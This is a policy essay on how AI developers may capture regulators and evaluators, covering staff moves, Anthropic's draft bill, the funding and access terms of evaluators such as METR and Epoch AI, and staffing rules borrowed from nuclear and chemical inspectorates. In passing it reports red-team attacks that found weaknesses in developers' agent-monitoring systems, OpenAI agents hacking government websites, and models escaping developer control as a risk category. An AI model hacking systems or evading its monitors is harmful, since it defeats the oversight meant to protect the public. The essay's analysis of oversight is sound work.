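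Dean Ball was the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan while working at the White House science office. He then spent time at a think tank, and in July 2026 joined OpenAI to lead its Strategic Futures team, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. He said the team would help the company's leadership shape policy on frontier AI. This sequence is consistent with a quid pro quo, but also with OpenAI hiring him because it already liked his views.

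The same difficulty arises with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, a Californian law requiring large AI developers to report on their safety standards and on incidents. Anthropic endorsed the law. In January 2026 he joined the trust that oversees Anthropic's public benefit mission, and later that year he became the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. It is not obvious why someone expecting a reward for leniency would recommend new duties. But the law's largest fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company earning $500 million, so supporting it cost Anthropic little.

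The Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group, keeps a public list of former Biden officials who have moved to AI companies (Beaty 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*). *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari 2026), published in the group's newsletter, presents these hires as a way to obtain lax regulation and lucrative contracts. The list can show how many people with knowledge of government now work for AI companies, but finding out what they did for those companies while in office would take a comparison like the one Tabakovic and Wollmann made for patent examiners.

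Some former officials join organisations that check developers. Stosz is now head of governance at Transluce, an evaluation laboratory that has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In September 2026 Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. The disclosure damaged a company Transluce had worked with, as the schooling hypothesis predicts for an organisation that sells its skill at finding faults.

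### Developers' part in drafting rules

Companies can influence a regulator more easily before its rules exist. In the best-known European case, Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023. He campaigned against strict duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. In November 2023, in the last weeks of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for such models with codes of conduct.

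The timing suggests that Mistral's view reached the French government, and a former minister would know whom to contact. But France had its own reasons to protect a national champion. Germany also had a developer to protect, Aleph Alpha, and Italy joined them without having a comparable company. The proposal also failed. The final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models and added further ones for models that pose a systemic risk, which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It does exempt openly released models from some of the ordinary duties, as Mistral wanted. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a former official changing a decision, but several governments and many other companies wanted the same thing.

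The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted between 2024 and July 2025. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, and the developers whose models the code would cover had separate workshops with the experts in charge. Campaign groups complained that these workshops gave companies privileged access. During the drafting, the experts moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of dangers that every developer of a risky model must assess to an optional list. They might have concluded that discrimination did not belong on a list of catastrophic dangers, and nobody has published evidence that a company's request caused the change. The final code also did not satisfy every developer, as Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

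American agencies collect views on AI through public comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations supplied more research and more legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture, Wagner's term for swamping officials with technical material.

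That is a useful correction, but the study's design makes swamping harder to see. Tran and colleagues removed appended reports, a likely place for bulk, to focus on what commenters themselves cited. They also held length constant, which removes the effect of writing more. They counted only written comments, and a public docket does not include meetings, telephone calls or drafts that companies send to congressional offices. Even a comment that an agency cites may change nothing. Tran and colleagues describe research by Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

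For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how regulatory capture happens in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions officials consider at all, and 13 named advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned the capture of academic research, nine mentioned information management, seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status companies, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

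Staff moves were not among the six most common answers, though most conflict-of-interest rules address them. The experts mainly worried that industry would cause regulation to be absent, weak or focused on some goals over others. The counts show how many experts thought of a channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The 17 experts also work in a small field and probably read and talk to one another, so their answers are best used as a list of channels to investigate.

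### A federal bill from Anthropic

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law on AI safety that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the government could block a model only to prevent a danger that was both foreseeable and imminent. The model would have to threaten to kill or severely injure more than 50 people, or to do over $1 billion of damage. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce officials who found such a danger would have to ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could act alone.

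Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points to further conditions in the text. The commerce secretary would have to personally approve the case and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would give the department's view no special weight, and an order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved everything again. Wiblin doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent.

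The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which would remove most of the leading state laws, including SB 53. Another clause lists the states' power to halt a dangerous model. As written, that clause is not connected to the part that overrides state law, so states would keep the power. But Wiblin sees no reason to include the clause unless the drafters meant to take the power away. Companies could pay their own evaluators if the fee did not depend on the findings.

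Much of the criticism of Anthropic's draft bill came from people who usually credit the company with caring about safety. Nathan Calvin thought the bill would leave the public less protected against catastrophe than existing law does. He objected that it required the court to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer but listed nothing to weigh on the other side. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects his comments in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the company's business interests appeared to have won out.

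Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was less critical, calling the draft reasonable and more than other leading developers had offered. He said its provisions on auditors' access to information were better than those in the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from two members of Congress. But the draft gave agencies almost no power to write rules, had weaker emergency powers than the Act and did not license auditors. He expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering companies the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

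Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the draft put ideas from the company's published June framework into legislative language, at policymakers' request, for a few offices already working on the subject. He promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the company would revisit the risk thresholds and ways to stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor. Wiblin replied that the promised changes still gave states no power to halt a model.

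The company had a reason other than profit for limiting federal discretion. The same administration had barred it from Pentagon contracts and cut off its best models for weeks, and Bullock notes that emergency powers are the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. Wiblin agrees, but argues that this supports leaving power with the states or letting state attorneys general petition the court as well. The draft did neither, so distrust of the president does not fully explain it.

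By early November the draft had angered critics but changed no law. It was still one of several competing proposals, and Baker Botts described it as an early, private text. The critics have a clear account of what the public interest requires and of what the company sought, but they lack the policy shift attributable to the company that Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture also requires. Anthropic's proposal did change. Politico published the text on 16 October, and by 18 October Cimino had promised revisions. Had the draft stayed private, congressional staff might have built on it without hearing these objections.

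### Disputes about motive

Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture" (Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). A month later, a draft executive order attributed state AI laws to a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" (Hendrix (2025), *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). When Anthropic published its framework in June 2026, Axios expected new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Sacks also attacked the October draft, arguing that its lower threshold for counting a system as a frontier model could catch much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups.

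Some market analysts agree with the charge that strict rules serve the strongest companies, which has a basis in Stigler's theory. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told the Associated Press that the leading developers were using safety to justify building a moat, shortly before they planned to sell shares to the public. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of the developers' calls for a slowdown suspicious because cheap Chinese models had begun to undercut them. But she thinks the companies have real safety concerns as well as commercial ones. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, also says many of these views are genuinely held, but he warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel".

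Mowshowitz thinks the charge misreads the developers. He points out that they discourage their employees from discussing the risk of catastrophe in public, and that the most worried ones keep resigning so they can speak. He argues that a company using fear as marketing would encourage them to speak. This is a good argument against the simplest version of the charge, that developers invented the danger to sell their products. It is weaker against a company that takes the danger seriously but wants to control how the public hears about it. Such a company would let its chief executive publish essays on risk but would still worry about an engineer who called for a complete stop.

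Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told the Associated Press he suspects that AI companies talk about caution to redirect the public's demand for action instead of using it. If he is right, a developer could sincerely endorse regulation and still weaken it by offering officials ready-made rules before they had worked out their own.

Officials at a verification agency would rarely be able to tell whether a developer honestly believed its new training method was safe or only wanted to sell the result, because it would submit the same tests and arguments either way. They would not need to settle the motive, but they would need staff who could judge the method without the developer's help. The American centre, with $10 million a year and no permanent head, is poorly placed to keep such staff.

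## Who pays AI evaluators and controls their access

Governments without enough specialists can turn to outside evaluators, which test AI models without working for the companies that build them. Some evaluators have the staff to question a developer's methods, but the developer usually decides whether they get access. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time.

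### Terms of an evaluation

METR, an American non-profit, studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. In June 2026 it published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR used the model over an online connection, so the model stayed on OpenAI's computers.

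METR had much less access in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals and tested GPT-4. It did not have the final version of the model and could not do further training, which can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss.

The 2026 summary opens with a note on independence. METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and received sensitive information, so OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR had accepted the same terms in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it judged a low-risk step beyond earlier models. Lawyers may have good reason to keep trade secrets out of print, but communications staff have a different job. Readers cannot know what the communications staff would have refused to approve, or whether METR softened a sentence because it expected a refusal.

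METR has still published critical findings about developers it works with. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covered the danger of AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's finding had no legal force, so Anthropic was free to keep its conclusion.

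Anthropic's report also rested on unpublished internal tests and monitoring. METR received some of this evidence through other projects but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Where METR relied on such evidence, readers had to trust METR's judgement.

METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments published between March 2023 and September 2026, and companies took part in 19 of them. The other three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Evaluators can examine such models without the developer's consent, but they need it for unreleased ones. A treaty agency with the right to demand copies of models would not have to bargain for access.

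Evaluators must also keep what they learn confidential. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This makes a leak like the one to KPMG less likely, but it also means fewer colleagues can question a judgement. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

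### Donations and free access

METR takes no money from AI companies and no payment for its risk assessments. It relies on donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute is among its supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, had earlier said that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, if those gifts made up less than half of its funding.

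METR accepts large amounts of free tokens, the units of text developers use to set charges for their models. It spends them on its own research and engineering as well as on tests. Its founder listed this free access among the conflicting incentives METR faced. Refusing cash does not remove METR's dependence on developers, because it could look for another donor if one withdrew, but only Anthropic can supply an unreleased Anthropic model.

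Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, also relies mainly on donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* names those who have given $70,000 or more, including the foundation Coefficient Giving, which gave over $22 million in October 2026. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune provides most of that foundation's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. METR receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, also invested early in Anthropic. These links are much weaker than a fee from the company under test, but most donors with enough money and interest in AI to fund this work probably have some stake in the industry.

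Developers cannot threaten the government budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, but they can still keep an unreleased model from it.

### The FrontierMath disclosure

In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing models) that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. At about the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

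OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch held back for its own tests. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the agreement had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner. OpenAI made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the problems.

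Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems, a lower score than in OpenAI's December test. This is weak evidence of cheating, because the version tested in December was different and probably used more computation per problem, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But outsiders had no way to check a verbal promise, and in December most people took o3's score as a result on an independent test.

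OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath problems that might not otherwise exist, so an agency that rejected every industry-funded test would lose useful ones. The agency could instead require a record of who paid for each test and who had seen the answers. A list of donors would not be enough, because OpenAI paid as a customer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to embed outside evaluators in their companies. He committed Anthropic to do so whether or not others followed, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. *Frontier AI Auditing* had argued in January 2026 for auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information, so that outsiders need not rely on companies "grading their own homework".

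Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted outside evaluators for short periods. According to METR's list of updates, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with Redwood Research, another non-profit. Both exercises found new weaknesses. Permanent on-site evaluation could also catch changes that developers make between releases, but the evaluators might have to rotate, as American nuclear inspectors do, to avoid growing too close to a company's staff.

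The promises do not give evaluators a right to stay. The Associated Press reported in November that the companies could limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. An evaluator who expected to lose her place after a critical report would have reason to soften it, even if a foundation paid her salary.

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord.

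American law protects the auditors of listed companies' accounts more firmly. A committee of independent directors must appoint the auditor and set its pay. A company that dismisses its auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements. The accord's auditor and board committee are similar, but a developer could legally drop its AI auditor after an unwelcome report. Even the legal protections are a minimum, since they did not stop KPMG from using stolen inspection plans to improve its results.

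### Competing ways to pay for oversight

Four funding models dominate the proposals for regular oversight of developers.

| Model | Who pays | Who usually chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer under review | The developer, from a list of licensed firms |
| Industry body under government supervision | Developers jointly | The body |
| Mandatory insurance | The developer, through premiums | The insurer |
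| Public funding | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | A government agency |

**Private verifiers.** Hadfield and Clark propose a market of private regulators in which the government would set only the required outcomes. They expect competition to produce monitoring technology that governments are unlikely to build, such as software that continually samples a company's records. A private regulator could also hold licences from several countries, which would help where governments cannot agree on a common regulator.

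The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organisations", which would report to federal overseers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that this would make verification its own field and attract engineers to it. If so, governments would gain experts whose careers did not depend on working for a developer.

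The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers, as borrowers do with credit rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would audit the verifiers against the outcomes it had set.

That check works best for frequent failures, such as fraudulent payments, which an auditor can count. Suppose the annual chance of catastrophe is 0.1% under good supervision and 1% under careless supervision. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99% under good supervision and 90% under careless supervision, so a clean record would be weak evidence of which one a country had. The government would therefore have to examine the verifiers' methods, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to buy.

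*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), which Dean Ball wrote before he joined OpenAI, proposes a voluntary scheme that would give participating developers protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Several private certifiers would compete on cost and technical standards, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. The legal protection would make a certificate very valuable to developers, which would also make a lenient certifier more attractive.

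LawAI reports that California's SB 813, which would have given certified developers a shield from liability, failed this session, while Connecticut created a pilot in 2026 that lets the state approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and letting the public report their misconduct. A register can expose bad auditors, but enrolment alone does not change who hires them. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*. A third-party auditor belongs to a separate organisation but can still get most of its income from one developer. Independence would also require rules on how much an auditor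 may earn from a client and when the client may dismiss it.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is an industry body that oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of the SEC, and the firms pay for it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA.

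Such a body could pay better than the civil service, and developers could not choose an easier examiner. Its main weakness is that the companies it judges would fund it. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber industry representatives, but Nguyen and colleagues note a worry about "composition drift", in which conflicts of interest among the public members gradually shift the board's priorities. FINRA also draws its income from thousands of firms, whereas five or six developers might supply almost all of an AI body's budget, so a threat from one of them to fight the next budget would have more influence.

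Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing funding by purpose. Only neutral funds would pay for defining "safe", industry would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a public-interest record, such as the research organisation RAND, would carry out the evaluations. They also propose putting multi-year funding and model access in the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

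**Mandatory insurance.** LawAI would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer would pay claims out of its own capital, which gives it a reason to assess risk carefully. Another LawAI post, whose author works for an AI insurer, makes a comparison with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets nothing for also protecting the neighbours, while an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood benefits from every such improvement.

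Insurers cannot yet assess AI risks well. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they cannot see which models their customers run, or check whether customers have the safety controls they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk without getting customers to reduce it. A legal right to inspect developers would help, but insurers would need the same scarce specialists as everyone else.

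Insurance also works badly for the largest disasters. Suppose an insurer with $2 billion in capital covers a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the insurer cannot lose more than its capital, so its expected loss is only $20 million, which would give it far too little reason to insist on safety. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, in which a developer makes regular payments to investors, who put up money and lose it if a defined disaster occurs. Bonds could bring in more capital than insurers have, but no payout would help after the kind of catastrophe that the draft treaties are meant to prevent.

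**Public funding.** A government budget removes developers' direct power over the evaluator's income. But governments may provide too little money or interfere with the work, as the small budget and frequent changes of leadership at the American testing centre suggest. Nguyen and colleagues also stress that, without guaranteed access, even an independent overseer could evaluate only what companies let it see.

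A compulsory levy could raise more. Trout (2024) proposed that developers above a certain computing threshold pay the government a fee for each training run, based on its risk, in return for insurance against disasters. The programme would also support safety research. As a hypothetical example, if five developers each spent $10 billion a year on research, a 1% levy would raise $500 million, fifty times the American centre's budget. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget through mandatory fees on its licensees.

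A fee for each training run would be a poor way to fund a treaty agency, because the agency's income would fall when it restricted training and rise when it allowed more. A levy on revenue from existing models would avoid this problem during a halt, but the agency would still depend on the industry's prosperity. Both draft treaties provide for state funding, which avoids this dependence.

### Research that developers finance

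Developers also fund research that evaluators later rely on. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, through an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million with several philanthropic backers. That December OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for work on controlling superhuman AI. Governments also fund such research. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million and partners that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and OpenAI added money in 2026.

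These grants pay for work that might otherwise not happen, some of which needs access to models that only developers can give. A government partner can also set the research agenda and leave the choice of projects to independent reviewers, but reviewers can choose only among proposals on topics the fund covers. If most grants go to testing whether models help people make weapons, researchers will develop good tests for that and few for dangers that attract less money. An agency that later needed a standard would have tests for some dangers and none for others, even though no company had asked it to ignore any.

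For a treaty agency, the funding gap would probably be widest in methods for enforcing a halt. Developers have commercial reasons to support research that makes their models safe enough to sell, but much less reason to pay for ways to detect a hidden training run or to judge whether a new technique makes a small run as dangerous as a large one. Chip makers might finance work on tracking chips, but they would benefit from the methods that interfered least with sales.

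A pooled fund would keep any one developer from rewarding or punishing a particular researcher. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for developers to finance independent assessments jointly. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. According to the proposal, philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support enough evaluators. In Gujarat, a central fund also paid the auditors, but researchers controlled it, not the plants. If the Forum ran the AI fund, developers would still decide together which assessments to fund.

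Nguyen and colleagues' plan to let industry pay only for testing tools would still leave industry with some influence. Officials tend to write rules around quantities they can measure, so whoever pays for the tools affects which rules seem practical. Nguyen and colleagues warn of a related danger, that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies feared. They want protected funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. A verification agency could apply the same idea by listing the measurements it needs to enforce the treaty and spending its members' money first on those that no company has offered to finance.

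## Staffing rules for an international AI agency

With public funding, a verification agency would not need developers' money, but it would still have to hire people who understand frontier training, most of whom work for developers. Two international inspectorates have also had to hire scarce specialists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and weapons sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997.

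### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

The IAEA and the OPCW both recruit people who already know how the plants they inspect work. Many IAEA inspectors come from national laboratories, nuclear companies or national regulators, and Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, has long trained them to measure nuclear material. Governments also lend the IAEA "cost-free experts" and keep paying their salaries. OPCW inspectors include chemical engineers from industry and former military specialists in chemical munitions. Staff of both bodies must not take instructions from any government or other outside source, but an expert on loan from a government laboratory may depend on that laboratory for her next promotion.

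Member states can refuse individual inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW sends each state the names, nationalities, ranks and experience of proposed inspectors. The state has 30 days to reject any of them without giving a reason. It can also withdraw its acceptance later with 30 days' notice, but it cannot remove anyone from an inspection team once it knows that the inspection is coming. If refusals leave the OPCW short of inspectors, the Director-General takes the matter to the Executive Council. The IAEA's model agreement with members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise requires the state's consent to each inspector. The IAEA's Board of Governors considers repeated refusals that would impede inspections.

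Iran used this right in September 2023. According to the IAEA, it removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned there, who had unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. The IAEA condemned the decision but conceded that the agreement formally permitted it. A diplomat quoted by Dawn (2023) said that Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors, and that the team already had no American or British members.

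A company could exploit the same right through its government. Neither text requires a state to explain a refusal, so a developer that disliked a strict inspector could ask its government to object and leave no public record of the request. The chemical weapons rule against late removals would stop the company from having an inspector removed in response to a particular visit, but not after a harsh report. An AI agency could require states to give written reasons for refusals, publish those reasons and limit how many inspectors a state may refuse each year.

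Secrecy rules are strict at both bodies. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids staff to reveal confidential information even after they leave, and makes them sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. Each post has a written description of the confidential information it requires, and staff may see only what they need. A similar rule might have prevented the leak of KPMG's inspection list. The OPCW's Director-General can discipline staff who break the rules and can waive their legal immunity in serious cases. Discipline has little effect on people who have already left, so deterring former inspectors depends largely on national courts.

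The same secrecy can protect a captured agency. OPCW staff may not tell anyone outside the organisation what they learn about a member state. Under such a rule, an inspector who thought her superiors had softened a finding about a company could not report it outside the agency. An AI agency would need an independent official who could hear such complaints and had the right to report directly to the Council.

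OPCW inspectors also depend on a plant's staff during a visit. An inspection starts with a briefing of up to three hours by the plant's representatives. Inspectors may not operate the plant, so they must ask its staff to run any process they want to see. But they choose what to examine and can bring their own approved equipment. For an AI agency, the equivalent of bringing equipment would be to run a developer's code on the agency's own chips instead of watching the developer's engineers run it.

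### The seven-year limit

The OPCW describes itself as a non-career organisation, and most of its professional staff may serve for only seven years in total. The limit lets more countries share the posts, but the OPCW loses people just as they become most useful. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) records that 35 inspectors, 21 of them team leaders, reached the end of their terms in 2023. The Covid-19 pandemic had given junior inspectors fewer chances to gain experience.

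Member states have loosened the limit several times. Since 2014 they have allowed the OPCW to rehire former inspectors, now for up to three years and only when no other qualified candidate is available. Rehired inspectors may fill at most 20% of inspector posts. In November 2023, OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the policy might limit the organisation's ability to do its work, and let the Director-General extend up to ten contracts at a time, each by one year and at most three times. Under OPCW (2025), former staff may also fill up to 20 posts for another seven years, normally after a break of at least three years.

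Regional politics slowed these changes. According to OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023), the vast majority of delegations supported modest changes in 2023, but some opposed rehiring because they feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. This objection would be stronger at an AI agency, since a few countries employ most frontier researchers.

None of these decisions sets conditions on where a returning inspector worked during her break. Unless another staff rule prevented it, she could spend three years at a chemical company and come back to inspect its plants. An AI agency that copied the arrangement would need to treat a returning inspector as it would a new recruit from her latest employer.

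A tenure limit also weakens the threat of dismissal. In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, an inspector expected to gain $300,000 by letting an irregularity pass and would lose a career worth $1 million if a back-check exposed her. If that $1 million is spread evenly over seven years, she has only about $143,000 left to lose in her final year. The lost pay alone would then not deter her, even if a back-check were certain.

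The agency could instead hold back some pay until several years after she leaves, and cancel it if anyone finds that she made a false report. With an extra $50,000 held back in each of the seven years, she would have about $493,000 at stake in her final year, and a 61% chance of a back-check would be enough to deter her. That is still about twice the 30% needed in the original example, so a short-term workforce requires either many more back-checks or a lot of deferred pay.

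### Pressure from states and from industry

The best-documented pressure on the OPCW and the IAEA has come from governments. In April 2002 OPCW member states dismissed its first Director-General, José Bustani, after a campaign led by the United States, which accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the United States objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention. In 2003 an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. Both draft AI treaties let the Council recall a Director-General, which could expose an AI agency's head to the same pressure.

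In November 2025 a Chinese foreign ministry official said that geopolitics was making the OPCW more politicised and threatening its tradition of consensus, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). China has its own interests in these disputes, so his complaint is better evidence that members are divided than of who caused the division.

Any OPCW member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspect site in another member's territory. This is the agency's strongest power, but OPCW (2025) reports that no state has used it since 1997. A state that made an accusation would risk retaliation, and embarrassment if inspectors found nothing. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty would make such inspections harder still by requiring consensus in the Council. An AI agency could avoid some of this reluctance by choosing a share of its special inspections at random, since those would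 not require one state to accuse another.

Evidence about industry's influence is much thinner. Nobody appears to have matched IAEA or OPCW inspectors' findings with the jobs they took afterwards, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patent examiners. Industry's interests are easiest to see in the inspection rules. The IAEA's model agreement requires the agency to avoid hampering a country's economic development, to ask for as little information as it needs and to protect commercial secrets. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it barred samples taken in the United States from being sent to laboratories abroad, which protected companies' secrets as well as the government's. Such concessions may have been necessary to get inspectors into private plants.

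Companies may also have less reason to capture these inspectorates than they would an AI agency. Most chemical companies have no wish to sell nerve gas. They mainly want to protect trade secrets and avoid interruptions, so they would gain little from a lenient inspector. Under a halt, by contrast, frontier developers would want to do what the treaty forbade. OPCW inspectors also visit many companies. According to OPCW (2024), the organisation planned 200 industry inspections that year, and the 82 it completed in one period between Council sessions involved 30 countries. An AI inspector might deal with the same five developers throughout her career. The lack of known scandals at the OPCW is therefore weak evidence that its staffing rules would protect an AI agency.

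### The pool of AI specialists

Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. An agency that needed 200 specialists would have to hire only 4% of the 5,000. If it hired only from the critical group, and that group numbered 500, it would need 40% of them. A halt would make these people easier to hire, but the agency could not be selective about where they had worked.

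As a hypothetical example, if the 200 specialists came in equal numbers from five developers and nobody were allowed to handle a former employer's cases, each developer's cases would exclude 40 people (20%) and leave 160. If 60% of the specialists came from one developer, its cases would exclude 120 people and leave only 80.

The 80 specialists could probably manage if the largest developer submitted only a fifth of the cases, which would take 40 people. But a company that employed most of the experts might well submit most of the cases too. If it submitted 60%, its cases would need 120 specialists, and a third of the work would go undone. The 120 former employees would have only 80 people's work to do on the other developers' cases. Depending on the draft treaty, the shortage could let runs through unreviewed or create a queue, and the agency would come under pressure to waive recusal.

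Recusal would also leave the largest developer's cases entirely to people from its competitors. They might be too strict with it out of old loyalty, or they might return to their former companies and use what they had learned. The developer could fairly complain, and the agency could respond by adopting a weak recusal rule.

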